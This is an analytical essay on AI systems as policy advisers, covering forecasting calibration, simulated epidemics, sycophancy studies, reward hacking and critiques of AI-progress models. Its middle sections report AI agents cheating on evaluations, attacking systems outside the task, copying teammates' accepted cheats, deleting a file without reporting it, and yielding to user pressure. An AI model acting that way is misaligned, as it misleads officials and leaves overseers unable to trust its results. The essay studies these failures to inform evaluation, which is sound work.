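| Strategy game, furthest date | −0.42 |
| Measles in US states, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
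| Measles in US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemic that authorities bring under control | −0.62 |
| Steady growth followed by a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| Covid cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in US cities, 3 years ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |

The stronger models recognised accelerating growth more precisely and raised their high estimates to follow it. When the trend broke, those estimates were far too high. Following the trend caused little error when growth was steady, because a linear projection does not diverge from the outcome as quickly as an exponential one. The ranges often widened, but in the wrong direction, so the fault differs slightly from false precision.

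Ordinary yes/no scoring missed the problem because it ignores how large a model's high estimate is. Suppose an epidemic causes 200 cases a week. Two models had each given a 40 per cent chance of more than 1,000 cases, so both get a Brier score of 0.16. But one had put its high estimate at 2,000 cases and the other at a million. That difference would matter a great deal to a health ministry that planned hospital beds around the high estimate, but most published tests of AI forecasting would not have revealed it.

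Merrill and colleagues chose the Covid, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the growth trend had broken, so those results do not show how often the problem occurs in practice. The measles result is better evidence because it covers 1,339 outbreaks between 1928 and 1962, chosen without regard to how severe they became. The stronger models' high estimates were better in the severe seasons but worse overall, because most seasons were ordinary. The strongest model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may behave differently.

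Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. Naming the country and start date reversed the pattern for Covid, though the models may have recalled how the pandemic went. The same information made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but added "But following the trend..." and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

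### From months to decades

The 297 questions in the Metaculus tournament of spring 2026 all resolved between January and May. Over such a short period, a forecaster can do well with a mistaken view of how the world works. If an adviser expects an economy to grow by 3 per cent a year and it grows by 2, the forecast of the economy's size is too high by about 0.2 per cent after three months and 63 per cent after fifty years. Rankings of forecasters can change within months. In the measles tests, the models that forecast best two weeks ahead tended to do worse than others twenty weeks ahead.

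Long-term forecasts also provide few independent tests. An adviser might make 300 forecasts for 2060 about energy, food and trade, but one major war could make most of them wrong at once. The results would therefore provide much less evidence than the results of 300 unrelated forecasts for next month, and they would arrive too late to help.

Adjusting an adviser's probabilities after the fact doesn't solve this. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small second model that corrects a language model's forecasts. This generally improves calibration, and the second model's estimate of its own uncertainty predicts errors better than the original model's stated confidence. But the second model learns from questions whose outcomes are already known, so a correction learned on elections and interest rates may not suit forecasts about the climate in 2060.

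Forecasters who are well calibrated on one subject can be poorly calibrated on another, even over short periods. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in November. A single miss like this is weak evidence of poor calibration, but errors in the same direction every year suggest a shared mistake.

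Advising on policy also requires predicting what would happen if a government acted. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these. Its researchers told him they thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a minister. Suppose governments usually introduce carbon taxes when the economy is strong. An adviser could then correctly predict that a country with a new carbon tax will probably grow quickly, even if the tax does nothing for growth. Measuring the tax's effect requires comparing the same country with and without it. The institute is testing AI systems on this in Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare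 the results. Researchers can't do this with a real economy, so success in the game would still leave open whether the adviser understands real taxes.

### A simulated mayor in an epidemic

An adviser that makes repeated decisions inside a simulation is easier to test, because researchers can run the same crisis many times. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had GPT-5 nano play Jennifer, the mayor of a city of one million people. Every week for a simulated year, the model received the latest case numbers and a few memories of earlier weeks, then chose how far to shut the city down, from 0 to 100 per cent.

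A conventional epidemic model calculated what happened next. In its simpler version, the number of people each infected person goes on to infect, early in the epidemic, is on average

R = 0.2 × 10 × (1 − 0.8 × G)

where 0.2 is the daily rate of transmission, 10 is the number of days that people stay infectious, and G is the shutdown level as a fraction. With the city open, R is 2 and cases grow. They begin to shrink only when G exceeds 0.625. In the other version, people also become more careful by themselves as cases rise, and relax as cases fall.

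Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan compared the basic mayor with three alternatives, running each version ten times in each world, for 80 runs. The first alternative received an extra paragraph explaining how infections cause more infections and how restrictions slow them. The second averaged the decisions of ten copies of the basic mayor, and the third combined both changes.

| Version | Total cases if people ignore the risk | Total cases if people adapt |
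|---|---|---|
| Extra paragraph | About a third fewer | About a third fewer |
| Ten copies averaged | About a third more | Slightly more |
| Both | About half as many | About a third fewer |

One paragraph therefore changed the outcome as much as many real policies might. The paragraph was true of the simulated city because the researchers had written both. The experiment shows that the model can apply a correct theory, but not that it can find one or choose between experts who disagree.

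The poor result from averaging is more surprising. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that one bad decision can spoil the average. If nine mayors choose 65 per cent and one chooses zero, the average is 58.5, and R rises from 0.96 to 1.06, so cases grow instead of shrinking. But a mayor acting alone would sometimes choose zero too, with nobody to moderate her decision. Their other explanation, inertia, seems more plausible. Last week's decision was the strongest predictor of this week's, so a group that starts with weak restrictions may keep them. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

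A mismatch between the printed prompt and the published algorithm may also have influenced the mayors. For comparison, the prompt gives the normal number of flu cases as 700 a week, but the algorithm presents the average number of new cases per day as the weekly number. An epidemic causing 700 cases a week would therefore appear to the mayor as 100. All the versions share this mismatch, so it cannot by itself explain why some did better, but it may have made all the mayors slow to act. Readers can find such details because Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan published the prompt, the algorithm and the code. Keepin similarly found the altered coal price in IIASA's input files.

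### Simulated people compared with real ones

The mayor tightens restrictions when cases rise and relaxes them when cases fall. This looks human, but it is weak evidence that she behaves like a real mayor, because almost any sensible rule would produce the same pattern. A stronger test compares simulated people's answers with real people's. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan cite Argyle and colleagues, who found that carefully prompted language models approximated the distribution of human survey answers. They also cite Park and colleagues, who tested more than a thousand simulated people against survey data.

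A model that does well on surveys may still behave unrealistically. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept. The Ultimatum Game is the same, except that the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. People usually offer more when the other player can refuse. Schmidt and colleagues, also cited by Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, found that GPT instead advised larger offers in the Dictator Game. Its advice reflected some idea of fairness but missed the risk of refusal. The same mistake would be serious in a simulation of a fuel tax, because the government needs to know how much people will accept before they protest.

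A simulation can also get the average right and still hide that risk. Suppose half of a country's farmers rate their anger about a fuel tax at 2 out of 10 and the other half at 8, while every simulated farmer rates it at 5. Both averages are 5. But if farmers protest at 7 or above, half the real farmers will protest and none of the simulated ones will. Researchers therefore need to compare the spread of answers and the differences between groups, as well as the averages. Running more copies of the same model doesn't correct this lack of variety, because every copy may share a tendency towards the middle.

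Prompt wording is another source of error. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues had earlier shown that the results of such simulations can depend on a prompt's phrasing and the order of its parts. Lorè and Heydari found that the framing of a strategic game strongly affected what language models chose. A team that simulates farmers with one prompt can report a very small margin of error after a thousand runs, because the margin reflects only the random variation between runs. Repeating the simulation with twenty reasonable wordings would give a better idea of the uncertainty.

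### Measuring the values behind the advice

The epidemic study contains two value assumptions. The prompt tells the mayor that "the default stance should be to keep the city open", which puts the burden of proof on restrictions. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan then judge the results by the number of cases and the accuracy of her forecasts, without counting the cost of closing businesses. Judged on cases alone, the best policy would be to shut the whole city all year. Where people adapted on their own, the informed mayor reduced cases mainly by acting sooner, with about the same overall restriction, so her advantage does not depend much on leaving out that cost. Where people ignored the risk, she had fewer cases but restricted the city more, so whether she did better depends on how much an open shop is worth compared with an infection.

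Those assumptions are at least written down. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that an AI system's developers also build values into it, and that a government that buys the system gives the developers some of its authority over such choices. They describe a risk but do not measure how far a particular model's values differ from those of voters.

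Researchers could test what discount rate an AI adviser uses when nobody has specified one. They would ask it whether to spend money now on a sea wall that would prevent a $1 billion loss a century from now, varying the wall's price. If it recommends the wall at $100 million but not at $150 million, it is discounting the future at between about 1.9 and 2.3 per cent a year. Repeating the question hundreds of times with different wordings would show whether the rate is stable.

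The adviser might have a good reason for this rate, such as expecting later generations to be richer. The researchers could therefore tell it to assume that people will be no richer in a century and that nobody can invest the money to compensate them. If the implied rate stayed near 2 per cent, only pure time preference could explain it under the Ramsey rule.

Similar questions could reveal other trade-offs. Researchers could ask the adviser to choose between saving each of a million Americans $224 and saving each of a million much poorer Indians $62, at the same cost. Choosing the Americans would suggest that it adds up dollars, while choosing the Indians would suggest that it gives more weight to losses among the poor. To measure its attitude to risk, they could ask it to choose between preventing a certain loss of $1 billion and removing a 10 per cent chance of losing $9 billion. The average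 loss from the risk is $900 million, so choosing to remove it would mean giving extra weight to catastrophes.

The test would have no single correct answer, but a government could compare the results with its own official rates and principles. It would also need to check that the adviser applies the same values in a full policy analysis, where the adviser may copy a discount rate from a report instead of using the one it chose in the test.

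### Whether stated reasons explain the answer

Asking the adviser which discount rate it used would be easier, but its answer might not match its choices. If it reports 4 per cent and still recommends the sea wall at $100 million, the stated rate cannot explain the recommendation, because at 4 per cent the wall's benefit is worth only about $20 million today.

When Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan averaged the decisions of ten mayors, they kept the written reasoning of only one. A record could therefore show a shutdown of 58.5 per cent next to an argument for keeping the city fully open, or for closing 65 per cent of it. The reasoning would explain one mayor's choice but not the policy the city adopted. Commercial forecasting systems that combine several models could have the same problem if they show users a single explanation.

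A model's explanation of its own answer may leave out what influenced that answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list unfaithful reasoning traces, written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer, among the things that make AI decisions hard to audit. Testing for this requires changing an input and checking whether the answer changes. In a Financial Times test of interest-rate forecasts, described by Good Judgment, an AI system wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Its accuracy matched the market's, which fits that explanation. To confirm it, researchers could hide the trackers and see whether the forecasts change. If showing the trackers changed 40 forecasts out of 100, and the system mentioned them in 30 of those 40, its explanations would have included the real influence in 75 per cent of the cases where the trackers changed the forecast.

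A rate like that would apply only to the kind of influence tested. A system that reliably mentions market prices could still never mention that the wording of the question had affected its answer. Researchers can also test only for influences they have thought of.

World3 was hard to understand because few readers could predict how its equations would behave together, but anyone with the technical report could replace the rule for life expectancy and see how many simulated people survived. With the Brazilian forecast, by contrast, a reader can see that Opus 4.6 considered a currency reform and then followed the trend, but not why it gave the reform so little weight. Merrill and colleagues concluded that changing the prompt could not reveal the reason, and that somebody would have to examine the model's internal workings.

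## Experiments on AI that agrees with its user and on people who defer to AI

AI systems get neutral questions in forecasting tournaments but seldom from officials. A minister who asks whether a flood barrier is worth building may already have promised to build it, and her wording may reveal this. Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could then lead an AI policy adviser to skew its analysis toward the result an official wants, without being asked to.

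### How a mild preference for agreement becomes a habit

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those the raters chose. Most researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people often prefer well-written sycophantic answers.

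Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 60 per cent of the time, so the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1. A model trained to win such comparisons does best by agreeing every time, not 60 per cent of the time. Developers restrain it with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. In the standard theory, the result is

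new odds of agreeing = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. If the model used to agree half the time and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1, so it agrees 98 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested whether preference training is the main cause of models agreeing with their users. They used three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. In one of three tests, a user describes his background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree with him about half the time.

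| Model | Before fine-tuning on examples | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

Across all three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late rise in the table was in OLMo 3 and came from a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check.

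This weakens the usual explanation but doesn't rule it out. Larger models may differ, and much of the fine-tuning material came from commercial models that had gone through preference training, so raters' tastes could have influenced the new models indirectly. This matters to a government buying an AI adviser because a developer could collect ratings very carefully and still teach the model flattery through the fine-tuning examples.

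### What current models do under pressure

Some older tests no longer distinguish between models. *Narration-of-Thought*, a 2026 paper on ethical reasoning, found that leading models scored close to zero on simple probes, such as whether a model retracts an answer when the user objects. The paper treats this as a limit of the test, not as proof that the problem has gone. Models do worse in longer conversations. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) took questions that three models had answered correctly twice and had a user state a wrong opinion. More answers flipped when the user repeated the opinion over several rounds.

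*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements of AI that agrees with its user. One language model plays a user who wants a particular answer and presses an AI adviser for it over five messages, adapting to each reply. In the running example, the user is a manager who wants a complaint that treats a colleague's missed deadline as deliberate, but has no evidence of intent. Another model then judges whether the adviser agreed, praised or recommended more than the evidence allowed.

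Across 390 such conversations, the failure rates of eight current models ranged from 26.2 per cent (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position because the user insisted, which happened in a third of the conversations on average. Of the failures the judge cited, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so an official who tests an AI adviser with one question will miss most of them.

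These rates probably exaggerate how often the models give way in ordinary use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a particular model give way, kept that one. The users were also simulated, and the test did not cover agents that use tools, as an AI adviser would when building a policy model.

A plain instruction to put accuracy first cut the failure rate from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But all eight models also became more likely to ignore or misrepresent what users said about their feelings and circumstances. A ministry can tolerate a cold adviser more easily than a distressed person can, but not one that misstates its situation. A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this problem in the four models tested and still cut sycophancy by roughly half or more.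 Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

An adviser could also become too stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing agreement can make a model worse at changing its mind for good reasons. Pulipaka and colleagues looked for this problem and found no case in 16 runs where a model held its position after the user gave sound new evidence. This is reassuring about instructing a model to resist its users, but retraining it to do so might have a different effect.

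### Five versions of a flood barrier

Good reasons can also lead an adviser astray if they all point the same way. Imagine an official who wants a flood barrier that costs $1 billion and asks an AI system to build a cost-benefit model. The model calculates the present value of the damage avoided:

benefit = D × [1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^n] / (r − g)

D is the damage avoided in the first year, g is its yearly growth, r is the discount rate and n is the barrier's life in years. The official rejects each version in which the barrier is too costly and asks whether the model has missed anything.

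| Version | What changes | Reason given | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D = $20 million, g = 1%, r = 4%, n = 50 | Starting assumptions | $512 million |
| 2 | Discount rate falls to 3% | Many economists recommend 3% or less | $625 million |
| 3 | Life rises to 80 years | A well-maintained barrier can last that long | $792 million |
| 4 | Damage grows by 1.5% a year | One forecast expects more building near the river | $921 million |
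| 5 | First-year damage rises to $23 million | Earlier versions left out lost working days | $1,059 million |

The official accepts the fifth version. The four changes give sixteen possible combinations of old and new assumptions, and the barrier passes in only one. The official was bound to arrive at that one by keeping every change that helped and stopping as soon as the result was favourable, even if every reason in the table is true and the AI system has told no lies.

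He also never asked about upkeep. At $5 million a year for 80 years, upkeep would add about $151 million to the cost, and the barrier would again fail the cost-benefit test. The AI system could have raised this at any point, but he asked each time for benefits that the analysis might have missed, and each answer was reasonable.

The test of yielding to pressure would not catch this, because the adviser changed its position only when there was a reason to. A different rule in *FIGS*, which requires a model to hold supporting and opposing evidence to the same standard, comes closer to catching it. The eight models broke that rule in 18 per cent of conversations on average.

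Even an adviser with no tendency to please would fairly often give the official the result he wanted. Suppose the barrier's true benefit is 80 per cent of its cost, and unbiased versions of the model vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A single version has a 9 per cent chance of showing a benefit above the cost. If the official can commission ten independent versions and keep the most favourable, the chance rises to about 62 per cent.

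### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can produce a misleading model even when its user has no preferred answer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". If a ministry told an agent to adjust a flood model until it matched thirty years of records to within 5 per cent, the agent could add a separate correction for each year. The model would then match the records exactly but be useless for predicting floods in later years.

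In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates ran from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

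The confidence intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1), so small differences between models mean little. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. Neither point could explain a gap as large as 0.8 to 62.8 per cent.

An AI model that is willing to disagree with its users may still cheat. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst score in both sets of tests. But Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic of the eight models in *FIGS*, and its successor, Grok 4.7, cheated in 50.9 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. A ministry that chose an AI adviser because it was willing to contradict officials could still get one that cheats on the ministry's acceptance tests.

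The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found models cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In its cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking systems outside the task. Cheating can be hard to detect. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), neither asking the models nor reading their written reasoning revealed every case. AISI cautioned that the behaviour need not involve anything like a human intention to deceive, though this makes no difference to someone relying on the result.

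### How cheating spreads through a team

Governments could have several agents work on a policy model and check one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how this can fail. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

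Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, including whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison alone doesn't prove that one cheat led to another, because some problems may have made every agent in a team more likely to cheat. Vaid therefore ran further experiments that changed only the record. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

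Approval increased cheating even when agents had no example to copy. When lone agents read a sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the check had accepted the earlier cheat, and 82 per cent cheated if it showed that the check had accepted it.

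Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to another. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, but most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only their notes.

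A policy team could face similar conditions. Suppose a ministry's software accepts any appraisal that follows the official template and shows benefits above costs. One agent's appraisal meets both criteria only because it counts the same benefit twice, and the software marks it as accepted. Vaid's results suggest that other agents that read it may copy the method, though he did not test anything like an economic appraisal.

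### Ten analysts worth fewer than two

A panel of AI analysts is therefore not a set of independent opinions. Suppose ten analysts estimate the benefit of the flood barrier and each is typically wrong by $200 million. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by only about $63 million, because the errors partly cancel. In general, the typical error of the average is

single error × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

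where n is the number of analysts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, the ten together are typically wrong by about $148 million, slightly worse than two independent analysts. A hundred would do hardly any better, at about $142 million.

AI analysts can make correlated errors even if they never communicate, since copies of one model share their training and different models tend to miss the same events. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect reliance on similarly tuned models to narrow the range of ideas that people express in public. Sycophancy adds another shared cause of error, because every analyst reads the same request from an official who hopes for a particular answer. The correlation could rise further if the analysts can also read one another's accepted work. An official who sees ten reports agree may become more confident than after reading one, even though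 the other nine add almost no evidence.

### What people do with the advice

These problems matter more because people may not notice bad advice. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, among the risks of using AI to evaluate policies. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which sycophantic models misled novices solving problems, made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. Another study found that sycophantic models made people less inclined to help others and more dependent on the AI.

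The effect on confidence may matter most for policy. A minister who consults a sycophantic adviser could become more confident in her plan without learning anything that supports it, and be less willing to listen to the next objection. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as a private feedback loop that hardens people's existing views, but they argue that it happens without measuring it.

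AI can also bring political opinions closer together. Medaglia describes experiments by Tessler and colleagues with more than 5,000 participants, in which an AI mediator helped people who disagreed on controversial topics find common ground. It wrote better statements of the group's shared opinion than human mediators did, and still included the minority's criticisms. A system that has to satisfy a whole group can't simply confirm one member's beliefs, as an official's private adviser could.

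A randomised experiment could measure how far officials defer. Researchers would give them questions with known answers, such as whether a past policy had reduced unemployment, and decide at random whether each official sees correct advice, wrong advice or none. Suppose officials are right 70 per cent of the time without advice, 90 per cent with correct advice and 40 per cent with wrong advice. If the adviser is right a fraction p of the time, they do better with it only when

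90p + 40 × (1 − p) > 70

which means p must exceed 60 per cent. Nobody can check whether an adviser meets that standard on questions about 2060, so even a precise measurement of deference would not show whether officials should listen to its long-term advice.

The same experiment could test whether explanations help. If an explanation makes all advice more convincing, officials might be right 95 per cent of the time with correct advice and 30 per cent with wrong advice. The adviser would then have to be right about 62 per cent of the time for its advice to help, which is slightly worse than without the explanation. If the explanation instead helped officials spot mistakes, they might still be right 90 per cent of the time with correct advice and 55 per cent with wrong advice, and the threshold would fall to 43 per cent. Asking officials whether they found an explanation useful could not distinguish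 these cases, because they might like both kinds equally.

Confidence figures would help only if they were accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 was overconfident in Nel's forecasting test, so an official who deferred most to its most confident forecasts would have trusted them too much.

The finding about novices doesn't show whether experts resist better. AISI's researchers are experts at testing AI, and they could not identify every cheat by questioning the models or reading their reasoning. Before publishing a result, they check the records of what the models did. A senior official may know far more about floods than a novice, but if she sees only the summary, that knowledge won't help her notice that a benefit was counted twice.

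### An adviser with no career to protect

Human advisers also please their clients, as when somebody tuned a 1966 study of breeder reactors. A consultant who tells a ministry that its favourite project is a waste of money may not get another contract. An AI system has no promotion or pension at stake, so it will attack a user's plan if he orders it to.

The experiments support this argument. One instruction reduced GPT-6 Astra's failure rate to 3.1 per cent, and few organisations could change their staff's behaviour that much with a memo. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a faulty test every time, even after seeing that the system had rewarded a teammate for exploiting it.

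AI advice is also easier to test for bias towards the client than a human consultant's advice, because a consultant would remember an earlier request. One of the tests that Yang and colleagues used retells a personal dispute from the other party's side. An AI that tells both sides they were in the right is biased towards whoever is asking. A ministry could similarly request the flood-barrier model in two separate conversations, once as a supporter of the project and once as an opponent. If the supporter gets a benefit of $1,059 million and the opponent gets $512 million, the difference shows how much the answer depends on who asked.

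Instructing an AI adviser to disagree does not by itself produce good advice. Suppose half of a ministry's plans are sound. If an adviser endorses 90 per cent of the sound plans and 70 per cent of the unsound ones, its endorsement raises the chance that a plan is sound only from 50 to 56 per cent. A stricter adviser that endorses 60 per cent of the sound plans and 10 per cent of the unsound ones raises that chance to 86 per cent. An adviser instructed to attack every plan provides no information about which plans are sound, though its particular objections may still be worth checking.

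An AI adviser has no career to protect, but it is still subject to commercial pressure. Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit when sycophantic models keep users engaged, while the users bear most of the risk. A developer that sells to governments also has contracts to renew.

The client usually controls the instructions as well. The official who wants the flood barrier can leave out the instruction to put accuracy first. He can also ask for the strongest case against the barrier and then omit it from the file he sends to the minister.

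## AI in actual policy work, and the disputed models of AI progress

Experiments can show how an AI adviser might mislead an official, but there is much less published evidence about what happens when governments use one. The best-documented cases, most of them from 2025, involve sorting, summarising and drafting.

### What governments have documented

In 2025 the Scottish Government used Consult, a tool built by the UK government's AI unit, on more than 2,000 responses to a consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool proposed themes for each question, officials corrected the list, and the tool then sorted the responses. Because this was its first live use, officials also read every response themselves. The UK government reported that the officials agreed with the tool most of the time and that the disagreements barely affected how the themes ranked. This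 is good evidence that the tool can count common arguments. But the ranking would hardly change if the tool missed a valid objection that only three people raised. Reading every response also took up the time the tool was meant to save, so later users have a reason to skip that check.

The UK's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024 and published an evaluation the next year. Most users were satisfied, and many said it saved them time on written work. The evaluators found no robust evidence that it made the department more productive. In observed tasks, staff who used it for spreadsheet analysis were slower and did worse work than colleagues without it. The groups were small and AI has improved greatly since, but the result shows why governments shouldn't judge an AI adviser by user satisfaction.

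Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the published report cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and repaid part of the fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. If so, the recommendations never depended on the false references, but readers of the first version could not have known that.

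There is less evidence of AI use in a report on children's health that a US presidential commission published in May 2025. Journalists found that it cited studies that did not exist, and some references contained traces typical of ChatGPT. The White House blamed formatting problems and did not say whether anyone had used AI. In both cases outsiders found the errors because anyone can look up a reference, but an invented number in a cost-benefit model would be harder to find.

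Other governments have announced more ambitious plans. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates said it would use AI to track the effects of its laws and suggest changes. It expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster, but gave no evidence about the quality of the laws.

None of these cases shows an AI-run simulation or appraisal changing a decision. Consult came closest to influencing one, but officials had read all the responses themselves, so nobody can separate its effect from that of their own reading.

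### A forecast with a feedback loop

Models of AI progress are more visible in policy debate, although people rather than AI systems build them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, as Forrester had to a House subcommittee in 1970.

His group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might automate AI research during 2027 and then become superintelligent. The story depends on a positive feedback loop like those in World3, with better AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. The team published a computer model of the timing alongside the story.

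The simpler version of that model started from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. The forecasters put the horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025, for a success rate of 80 per cent, and assumed that it would first double in 4.5 months. In the version that caused most controversy, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before:

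months needed for n doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

One forecaster thought that AI would match the best human programmers when its horizon reached about six weeks of work, which takes ten doublings, or about 29 months. Another forecaster, Eli Lifland, thought the horizon would have to reach ten years of work, which takes about 16 doublings but only 37 months. The formula never gives more than 45 months, however long the required horizon, because the doublings get shorter so quickly. The full model shortened these times further to allow for AI speeding up research.

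### What a critic found in the code

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) objected to this ceiling. Under the formula, starting the horizon at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would delay the six-week horizon by only about 15 months. titotal also objected that the forecasters gave little evidence for the 10 per cent and treated it as certain, although few parameters mattered more.

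The data did not determine the shape of the curve either. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them almost equally well. One gave a time horizon of a few months by 2030, and the other gave an infinite one. World3's calibrations had the same problem, since several sets of constants fitted the historical data.

There were also problems with how the team presented the model. A widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative. In the code for the team's preferred, more complicated version, the forecasters had entered their own estimates of when AI would pass a test of AI research skills, although the model had seemed to rest on a curve fitted to that test. Lifland said the curve had "informed" the estimates, but they differed considerably from its results.

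The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. Under that rule, an AI system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling, and the absurd result disappears. The reply is coherent, but it gives no evidence for the 10 per cent figure. The team defended that figure by arguing that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually be faster than exponential. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how soon the acceleration starts.

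The team also acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting one bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder, which is equally likely to arrive before or after that date, by nine months. With all the corrections, the simpler model's median under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. The team said, correctly, that this still left a substantial chance of an early arrival, but the model no longer made arrival by the end of 2027 more likely than not.

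### From computing power to an automated coder

The team replaced the model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with projections of how much computing power and how many researchers a leading company will have. It measures the capability of AI by "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As effective compute rises, AI automates a larger share of coding. More coding labour allows more experiments, though computing power limits how many the company can run. The model multiplies the number of experiments by "research taste", the skill of choosing good ones, to get research effort. That effort improves the software:

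yearly growth of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

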